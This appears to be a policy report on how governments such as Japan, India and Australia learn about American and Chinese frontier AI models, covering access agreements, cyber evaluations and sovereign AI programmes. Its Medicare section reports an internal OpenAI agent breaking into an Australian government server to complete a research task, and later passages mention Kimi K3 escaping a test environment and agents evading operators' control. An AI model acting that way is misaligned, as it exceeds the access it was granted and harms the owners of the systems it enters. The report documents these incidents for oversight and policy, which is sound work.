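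Anthropic described its work with Japan in March 2026, when it announced a similar agreement with Australia. It wrote that "early access and technical information sharing" with the American, British and Japanese institutes had helped governments form an independent view of where frontier AI is heading. This suggests that Japanese testers have seen some models early. But Anthropic described the three institutes together and named no model, so its statement is much weaker evidence than the test results that Britain's AISI has published.

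Japanese law adds little to what the government can find out. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy. It lets the state study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance based on what it learns. The Act contains no fines or other penalties, so a developer that refused to answer a ministry's questions would risk only bad publicity and perhaps the loss of some government business.

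Japan sought access to Claude Mythos Preview from the United States in the spring of 2026, Jiji Press reports. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who visited Japan until 13 May, said that the Japanese government and the country's financial institutions would have the model within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Japan government to get access to Anthropic’s latest AI*. The two countries had also pledged to respond together to cyberattacks on financial systems. Finance ministers do not usually announce when a private company will supply a product to a foreign government. Bessent's role is consistent with earlier reports that Anthropic thought it needed American approval before giving any foreign government access.

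Access came nearly a week later than Bessent had indicated. On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it had given about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to Mythos. The Japanese finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that her government and several financial institutions were among them (*Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*). Major Japanese banks had received OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber the week before (Japan Today, *Gov't, banks given access to latest Anthropic AI model for security*).

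Until then, Japanese officials had to prepare for the model using other people's descriptions, without being able to try it. On 22 May the Financial Services Agency urged banks to take short-term precautions against AI-assisted attacks, including the drastic option of suspending their systems. Japan received Mythos Preview eight weeks after Anthropic announced it and one week before Fable 5 went on general sale, so it gained only a short lead over everyone else.

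The access was for defence, and ministers spoke of strengthening banks and the country's resilience to cyberattacks, not of measuring what the model could do. A bank that uses Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own software learns something about the model's skill, and can tell its regulator. Japanese banks also have commercial contact with Anthropic. Telecompaper's *NEC, Anthropic and eight financial institutions launch AI collaboration initiative* describes a joint project on using AI in financial services, with members including Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group. Through such projects, companies learn how reliable a product is in their own work, but little about models that Anthropic has not yet released.

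### India

India may have received Mythos Preview at the same time as Japan, but the evidence is weaker. Anthropic didn't publish the list of new countries. Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders* cites a Financial Times report that named India and South Korea among them. The same report named ENISA, which still had no access a month later, so it doesn't show that an Indian official has used the model.

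India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 and planned it as a network of universities and research bodies rather than a single laboratory. That November, the government published AI governance guidelines, which Hill (2025) describes as encouraging responsible adoption. The guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, so they give the institute no right to a developer's test results.

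The Indian government had more influence as host of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, developers promised to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their models, and to improve testing in more languages and local settings. Both promises are useful to India, because usage data can show which jobs AI is changing, and a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Tamil. But the commitments don't cover dangerous capabilities, security or unreleased models, and developers can break them without penalty.

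India also has regular contact with the companies because it is one of their largest markets. OpenAI has an office in New Delhi and Anthropic has one in Bengaluru. Local offices make it easier for a ministry to reach the right person at headquarters after an incident. But they mainly sell and support products, so a ministry can't expect their staff to know much about the next model or to be free to discuss it.

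### Australia's agreements

Australia signed several agreements on AI safety in the first half of 2026. Its 1 April memorandum with Anthropic provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies including Australia's AI Safety Institute, to promote a shared understanding of new capabilities and risks (Australian Government, 2026). It does not mention early access, joint tests or incident reporting, and the parties did not intend it to have legal effect.

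Anthropic's announcement went further than the document that the minister signed. Anthropic (2026) wrote that it would share its findings on emerging capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. In its own announcement, the Australian Government mentioned only the company's intent to work with the institute on understanding advanced AI. An Australian official who wanted to hold Anthropic to a joint evaluation would have to cite the company's website rather than the signed document.

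A memorandum with Microsoft followed on 23 April. The Australian Government (2026) and the company plan to hold exchanges on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and to research people's emotional dependence on chatbots. This memorandum also has no legal effect, and it does not cover incidents or testing before release.

The Australian institute that was supposed to benefit from these agreements was barely running, and in late May 2026 the government still described it as being set up. Ministers had announced it in November 2025 and expected it to start work in early 2026, according to MLex's *New AI safety institute to respond to risks, harms, Australian government says* (2025). IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that it had A$30 million and an advisory role without statutory powers.

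Australia has another memorandum, with Britain. According to the Australian Government's (2026) summary, the two countries' institutes aim to share information on emerging capabilities and risks and on good ways to test models. This could be more useful to Australia than its agreements with companies, because Britain's AISI has results that Australian testers could not produce. But Australia can receive only what AISI has learned and is free to pass on. When Claude Mythos 5.1 came out, for example, AISI had no test results to share.

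Australia's experience with Mythos Preview was much like Japan's. In April a spokesperson for the home affairs minister said the government was "working with" Anthropic and similar companies. TechRadar's *Australia joins countries trialing Claude Mythos* did not establish whether this meant officials had the model. Apparently they did not, since Information Age later reported that Anthropic had briefed government agencies without giving them access. It also reported that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, welcomed the expansion to Australia in June.

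### The Medicare break-in

In the same month, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. None of the agreements obliged OpenAI to tell the government. Most of the details come from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from these messages.

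| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent gets into the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cyber security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
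| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute know, nine days after the email |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June, because it was still that day in California. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without a password. According to OpenAI's email, the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

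The Australian prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it, then knew for at least 29 days before telling Australia. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had emailed an address for tips from the public, and nobody at the agency read the email for almost 36 hours, but this was only a small part of the total delay.

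Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had treated the matter as a technical one and wanted to reach technical counterparts. He accepted that neither reason was good enough. Services Australia could not start to repair the portal until it knew of the flaw, and until then someone with worse intentions could have used it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that AI had cut the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

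Contact between leaders didn't help. HeadTopics, which reposts other outlets' news, adds that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before OpenAI formally notified the government. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the break-in by then. OpenAI's president signed a memorandum with the state of South Australia in August, the same month the security team documented the break-in. techAU's *South Australia just inked a historic AI deal with OpenAI* describes that agreement as mainly about adopting AI, training workers and attracting investment, though the state also hopes to use the tools for its cyber defences.

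### What Australia could not have known

Services Australia could in principle have discovered the intrusion itself, since the agent ran commands on its server and left a file there, but it had not done so in nearly three months. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

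Even a perfect record of the server's activity could not have shown that the intruder was an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, or that its task was to collect figures on medical spending. An analyst without those facts might reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service or a criminal, and would have looked for stolen records rather than a faulty training environment.

Australia also could not have seen the wider pattern, because each victim sees only its own intrusion. OpenAI, which can search its records of all the intrusions, has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 processors to examine around 50 petabytes of data, costing more than $500,000 a day. It is checking tests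 as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

Australia could check some of what OpenAI reported. Australian staff confirmed the vulnerability within two working days of starting, with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them. But Australia has to trust OpenAI on how many other incidents the search has found. It also has to trust Anthropic, whose head of safeguards told the inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving Australian government websites. Anthropic has admitted to break-ins elsewhere, which makes its answer somewhat more credible, but no Australian body can repeat the search.

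OpenAI's reporting has since improved in at least one case, when it told the state government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon said that the company now monitors models in real time during training and raises an alarm if they use the internet in a way they shouldn't. In its public apology on 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company also promised to help develop ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents.

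These improvements are still voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to report such cases, and said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. In July, before the Australian government had heard about the Medicare case, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News in *'Literally terrifying'* that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

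### Australia's plans for a legal duty

The Medicare case changed Australian policy. In May 2026 a minister said Australia had no single AI regulator because the technology would be part of the whole economy (MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026)). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident and said it would create an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber security incidents quickly to the government. The government wants to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

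Until then, Australia has little legal power over the company. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

A reporting deadline would deal with the 29 days during which OpenAI knew about the intrusion and said nothing. It would not by itself deal with the 54 days before that, since a company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. If the deadline starts only when the company becomes aware, a careless company might even gain by not looking. The law would therefore also need to require monitoring, which the proposed offence could do if "reasonable steps" included it. In November the government had not said how long companies would have to report, though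 those that report on time are expected to receive some protection from penalties.

Reports of this kind would have to come from the developer. Schwab and colleagues found that reporting duties in the jurisdictions they studied mostly use channels set up under older rules, and fall on the organisations that deploy or buy AI. Such a duty would not have helped in the Medicare case, because the victim had not deployed the agent and did not know it existed.

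The plan for independent checks is less certain. According to Information Age, the AI Safety Institute would assess the models, but the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough skilled people. The institute's A$30 million is a fraction of what AISI has received. A parliamentary committee whose wide remit includes national security and home-grown AI was due to report on 30 November, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026).

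### South Korea, Singapore and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied to foreign developers since 22 January 2026. It requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in the country. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks over the model's life and report to the science ministry on how they do it. The ministry can also investigate suspected violations. South Korea can therefore require answers from companies, while Japan relies on them to answer voluntarily. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), far less than OpenAI spends each day searching its own records for incidents, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

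Singapore has built its expertise through joint testing. Its institute, at Nanyang Technological University, led much of the international network of institutes' work on AI agents. That work gives its testers experience with several languages, but not access to closed models before release.

Canada and Australia signed a memorandum between their safety institutes in March 2026 (Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026)). Two institutes can share the cost of developing tests and compare their findings, but neither can give the other information that a company has not given to either of them. OpenAI's models entered government systems in both countries.

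### Countries without a testing body

Many countries have no AI institute and no regular contact with a frontier developer. Some are seeking legal powers first. Schwab and colleagues note that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on providers among the jurisdictions they studied. Even if these become law, the governments will need people who can judge what providers tell them.

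For other countries, a speech by a company's chief executive may be the most direct contact available. On 23 September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Such a briefing can persuade a foreign minister to take the subject seriously, and diplomats can question the people who run the companies. But the companies choose what to disclose, and they can't describe an unrepaired flaw or a working jailbreak in a public meeting. The Council has only fifteen members, so most states could listen but not ask questions.

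A government in this position is more likely to learn something specific from a notice about an intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI's message to Services Australia shows how easily such a notice can fail to reach the right people, even in a rich country with a cyber security centre that works around the clock. A smaller state might not read the email for weeks, or might have nobody who could confirm the flaw. Publishing one monitored address for urgent reports would cost very little and remove one source of delay.

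The table compares the six countries. "Unclear" means that the public evidence does not settle the point.

| Country | Direct agreement with a US developer | Legal power over developers | Testing body | Documented early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Memorandum between its institute and Anthropic | Guidance and requests, no fines | Institute since 2024 | Anthropic implies it without naming a model; Mythos Preview from June 2026 |
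| India | Voluntary summit commitments | Existing general laws | Institute organised as a research network | Mythos Preview reported but unconfirmed |
| Australia | Memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft | No specific duty yet; bill planned for 2027 | Institute announced in November 2025 | Mythos Preview from June 2026 |
| South Korea | Unclear | Risk reports and investigations, small fines | Institute in the international network | Mythos Preview reported but unconfirmed |
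| Singapore | Unclear | Mainly voluntary guidance | Institute with experience of leading joint tests | Unclear |
| Canada | Unclear | Mainly voluntary guidance | Institute in the international network | Unclear |

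## How do allied governments learn about Chinese frontier AI?

Singapore or Canada can test a leading Chinese model without a memorandum or help from Washington. Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. Testers can also remove the model's refusals if they have the weights. The leading American developers keep their weights private and turn off filters only for a few trusted institutes.

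Allied governments can study the weights that a Chinese company chooses to release, but these don't show what the company is training now, how many chips it has or what it does for the Chinese state.

### Tests on downloaded models

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. American testers at CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on their own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or cut them off. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

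GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports a similar result for cyber skills. Testers gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before its release, and V4-Pro matched one from five months before its own. On the long attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

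AISI therefore put the two models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On The Last Ones, one of the long attacks, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had never been the best model at cyber tasks. However, AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

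AISI warns that its study doesn't support conclusions about other abilities. In biology, for instance, the public evidence is thinner. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a CNAS report, reports that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. But R1 dates from January 2025, and a good score on a written test doesn't show that a model could help someone in a laboratory.

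CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber security, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public. However, CAISI has an interest of its own, since its instructions include securing American dominance in AI standards.

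A developer can still limit what outsiders test before it publishes the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, one week after the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched the model and before it released the weights. The hosting arrangements restricted the testers to a few cyber evaluations, so their overall cyber score depends on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any task, while the best American models did in about 20. It completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest models. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence.

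The administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing on leading models, but CAISI's findings on Chinese models continued to appear over the summer. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, put Z.ai's August model, GLM-5.3, about four months behind leading American systems in cyber security.

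### Turning test scores into months

CAISI's method for combining benchmarks comes from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as a question, and estimates an ability θ for the model and a difficulty δ for the task. The probability that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI rescales ability so that every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a difference of 460 points, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

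The next step is to find when a closed model first reached the Chinese model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as the open model's release date minus the earliest date on which a closed model had done at least as well. On the index it uses, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was released on 5 March, so the gap is 103 days, or 3.4 months.

A closed model rarely has exactly the same score as the open model being compared. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 notes that an analyst can compare the open model with the closed model just above or below it, or draw smooth trend lines and measure the distance between them. CAISI uses trend lines. The choice of tests also affects the result, as the estimates for GLM-5.2 show.

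| Test of GLM-5.2 | Source | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| 32-step simulated attack | UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Even the choice of statistical rule can change the estimated lag between open and closed models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far back it had to go to find a closed frontier that was not significantly better than the best open model. The average was four months. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the same data gave six months.

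Public benchmarks probably overstate the ability of open models, because developers can train on the questions or on very similar ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. It also mentions that testing can understate the ability of Chinese models, because evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run them through third-party hosts, which can be badly configured. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting the models itself.

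Open models and Chinese models are also different groups. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. It had earlier estimated that open models lagged by only 3 months over roughly the same period, partly because some of the best early open models, such as Meta's Llama, were American.

Security ministries are most likely to misread these estimates as forecasts. A lag of four months means that the best open model today is about as good as the best closed model of four months ago, not that open models will match today's best closed model in four months. AISI says that its result does not predict when open models will repeat the jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. All these lags are measured from public release dates, so they exclude the time an American developer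 had a model to itself before release.

### Papers, chips and accusations

Chinese developers publish technical papers with their models. These papers are useful for learning how a model works but less reliable on how well it performs, as DeepSeek's figures show. Developers can also leave out whole subjects. Z.ai, for example, published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber skills, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. Developers' admissions of weaknesses deserve more trust, for the same reason as American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Moonshot's warning that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when its instructions are ambiguous.

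Z.ai has been listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026, so it has to publish accounts, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to do as private companies. These accounts can show how much Z.ai spends and earns, but not what its next model can do.

Analysts who read Chinese can follow official documents and the local press. Colville does this in *Closing in on Mythos 5* for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, so Australia has some expertise of its own. He warns that Chinese data is notoriously unreliable. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes foreign observers mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements. A plan from Beijing is good evidence of what officials want, but a ministry should not count the data centres in it as existing capacity.

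Chip data gives a rough limit on what Chinese companies can train in secret, but the limit is uncertain because customs records don't include smuggled chips. Intelligence services may know more, but a government outside the closest alliances probably won't see their reports. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put some of its evidence on Chinese AI in a classified annex. Another annex, on Zhipu and the Chinese army's Cyberspace Force, is public, but an ally would need its own intelligence to check it.

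The committee also concludes that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities extracted from American models, mainly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. The conclusion may be right, but it comes from politicians whose first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative to Chinese models.

Some individual accusations are weak. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the software company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They did not prove it, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, did not reply to Axios. Axios notes that distillation could explain why Chinese models have caught up so quickly, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers it as a reason Kimi K3 is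 still behind. Both could be true if copying a model's answers passes on common skills better than rare ones. But an explanation that fits either result is hard to test from outside. The best evidence would be the account logs that OpenAI and Anthropic hold.

Allies have the same difficulty with claims about misuse. Anthropic relied on its own records when it blamed a Chinese state group for the 2025 attacks that used its coding agent. In October 2026, researchers at the American security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from publicity about them.

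### American help in measuring Chinese models

An ally can measure GLM-5.2's capabilities without American help. To say how far the model trails the best American ones, the ally also needs results for those models, preferably with their filters off. CAISI and AISI had access to American models without filters when they made their comparisons. If an ally tests through an ordinary account, refusals by the American models could make GLM-5.2 look better at hacking than they are.

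Some of CAISI's most informative tests are private. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, but the two models scored nearly the same on two of the public mathematics tests. Keeping PortBench private stops developers from training on it, but allies then have to take the result on trust.

Private companies provide some of the information that governments lack, though they have their own interests. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for its own model, Mythos. As a rival, Anthropic has reasons to make a Chinese model look dangerous, but this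 comparison also makes its own lead look small, so it is unlikely to be simple advertising.

CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release and to coordinate its response with allies, according to Huxiu. CAISI took seven days to publish its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro and 22 days for GLM-5.2. Faster American assessments would help governments that have no testers, but they might also tempt governments that do have testers to wait for the American results instead of testing the models themselves.

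Running the largest models requires powerful hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and CAISI used several kinds of advanced Nvidia processor for the smaller GLM-5.2. Each test costs little by comparison. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its long attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, against $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A small institute could afford many such tests if it could rent the machines and find the staff.

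### Direct contact

Chinese companies have made a few promises to foreign governments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu (now Z.ai) was among the first sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to set limits on severe risks and explain publicly how they meet them. Signatories also agreed to share more sensitive details with trusted bodies, including their home governments. Z.ai's home government is China's, so the pledge gives Britain or Japan no clear claim to those details.

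Official contact is regular but shallow. China takes part in the International AI Safety Report but not in the international network of testing institutes. It also hosts conferences, including the World AI Conference in Shanghai and the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Foreign officials can meet developers there and learn what Beijing wants to promote, but they are unlikely to obtain unpublished test results.

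The EU can demand answers from AI companies, and in August 2026 it sent requests to some Chinese companies, among others. Its strictest rules may not automatically apply to all of them. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Larger models such as Kimi K3 may well be above it, and the European Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk. But a company that earns little in Europe has less reason to fear a fine, and an order to withdraw a model would not delete copies people have already downloaded.

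The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue about AI, after a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios reported that the plans also included a channel for AI incidents. The channel could give Washington information that testing published weights cannot, such as a warning that an unreleased Chinese model has escaped its developer's control. Allies are not part of the dialogue. If such a model broke into an Australian government website, Beijing might tell Washington, and Australia would then depend on the Americans to pass on the message.

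### Do governments know more about Chinese models than American ones?

Most governments can learn about Chinese models with published weights by downloading and studying them. Japan waited eight weeks for access to Mythos Preview, but it could download GLM-5.2 immediately and study it for as long as it liked. Outside estimates of how companies trained their models are also often more certain for Chinese models than for American ones. Epoch AI labels its training figure for DeepSeek-R1 "Confident" and its figure for GPT-5 "Speculative", and it gives no figure for Claude Opus 4.

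Governments can also observe some failures themselves, without the developer telling them. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of one of AISI's test environments, although it did not try to enter other companies' websites.

Allied governments know less, however, about work inside Chinese companies than inside American ones. American developers publish some information about their internal use of models, and Britain has tested several American models before release. There is no public record of a foreign government testing an unreleased Chinese model with its developer's help. By October 2026, Reuters had found at least 20 studies of deceptive or evasive behaviour by agents powered by Chinese models, but no evidence that any such agent had escaped its operators' control, as some American agents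 had. This may be because of safer practices or weaker models, but escapes may also have gone unreported. The American cases became known largely because OpenAI and Anthropic reported them.

Military and intelligence uses are even better hidden. Qian argues that American fears of a secret Chinese advantage persist even though evaluations keep showing that China lags. Published weights can't show whether such an advantage exists, because a state that had one would not release the models behind it. Limited chip supplies make a large hidden lead less likely, but nobody outside China knows the supply precisely.

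China can also close this route for future models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts expected Beijing to reconsider its rules on open weights. In October the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and its draft could also restrict the overseas use of models it considers "world-leading". By November, Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber skills of their newest flagship models. A foreign tester can still try a closed Chinese model through an ordinary account, if the company offers one, but the developer could see the test questions and block the tester. Governments can keep the weights they have already downloaded, but these will become less informative about the newest Chinese models over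 time.

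## Does building models at home give a government first-hand knowledge?

A government that cannot count on American or Chinese developers could pay for a model of its own. Most governments that fund such sovereign AI projects want control over a technology their economies depend on, but some supporters also hope to gain knowledge. They argue that people who train a large model learn how its abilities arise and can then judge what OpenAI or Anthropic claims. A country with such people would therefore depend less on the companies for information.

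The first two steps of the argument hold within limits. The conclusion is weaker, because most of the people who learn from building models work for private companies, and because even great skill does not reveal what a foreign developer is doing in private.

### The French council's case

Soon after the American export controls of June 2026, the French AI and Digital Council argued for building models in Europe. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) calls Europe's over-reliance on American and Chinese models a first-order vulnerability and warns against giving up model development to concentrate on applications. The council wants Europe to do frontier research beyond what its public laboratories and start-ups do now. Publicly financed supercomputers such as Alice Recoque in France and Jupiter in Germany would supply part of the computing power.

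The council doubts that data centres on French soil would be enough. They might help France bargain with Washington, but an American company could still switch off a service that runs in them. If American companies also used most of the processors, France would gain little control over its data.

The case for building models at home is mostly about autonomy and competitiveness, but doing so can also help a government stay informed by keeping skilled people in the country. According to the French AI and Digital Council, developers in France have very few chances to work at the frontier, whether designing or evaluating models, outside Mistral and AMI Labs, a Paris research company. If so, a country that builds no models will struggle to keep the people who could test models built elsewhere. The council also fears that the trend away from open models will make independent audits harder.

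The note is less convincing on how dangerous the models are. It treats the loss of Mythos as a serious blow to European cyber security, but describes warnings about catastrophic AI risk as part of a strategy by big technology companies to keep control. Both views could be right, since a model can be useful to defenders without being catastrophic. But a government has to test Mythos to find out how dangerous it is, and Britain's AISI had already done that without the state building a model.

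### Who learns from five national programmes

| Programme | Public support | Model | Who gains most of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| France: Mistral | Small stake held by the state bank Bpifrance; public contracts | Mistral Large 4, autumn 2026 | The company |
| UK: Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | None planned at its launch | The companies and researchers it backs |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years; more than 38,000 processors | Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, February 2026 | The companies |
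| South Korea: foundation-model project | About 530 billion won (about $380 million) | Competing models from several teams | The companies, and to some extent the science ministry |
| Switzerland: Apertus | Public universities and supercomputer | Apertus, up to 70 billion parameters, September 2025 | Public researchers, and anyone who reads their work |

Mistral's engineers don't answer to a minister, even though the French state owns a small stake in the company and the armed forces use its models. Mistral has released Large 4 with open weights, so French officials can study the finished model closely, as can officials in other countries, such as Japan. France's advantage is that many of the people who trained the model live in Paris, where a ministry could consult or hire them.

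Britain created its Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 to back British companies and research, not to train a national rival to GPT. An investor can ask to see a company's accounts and perhaps its plans, but it doesn't learn why a training run failed unless its technical staff work alongside the company's.

India's government rents out processors at subsidised prices. It chose the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam to build a national model and gave it the use of 4,096 advanced Nvidia chips. Woodward and Rogoyski describe India as seeking relevance in deployment rather than parity at the frontier, with models trained on Indian languages and used in health and education. The state can therefore learn what training costs and how a model behaves in Hindi or Tamil. The detailed know-how stays with Sarvam unless its contract requires it to share.

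South Korea's science ministry is in a better position to learn. In August 2025 it chose five teams, gave them processors and data, and set a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It reviews the teams regularly and drops some each time, so officials and their expert advisers have to look at how each team built its model. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud because its model relied on a component from Alibaba's Qwen and so did not count as the team's own work. The ministry would find it much harder to get OpenAI to explain where the parts of its models come from.

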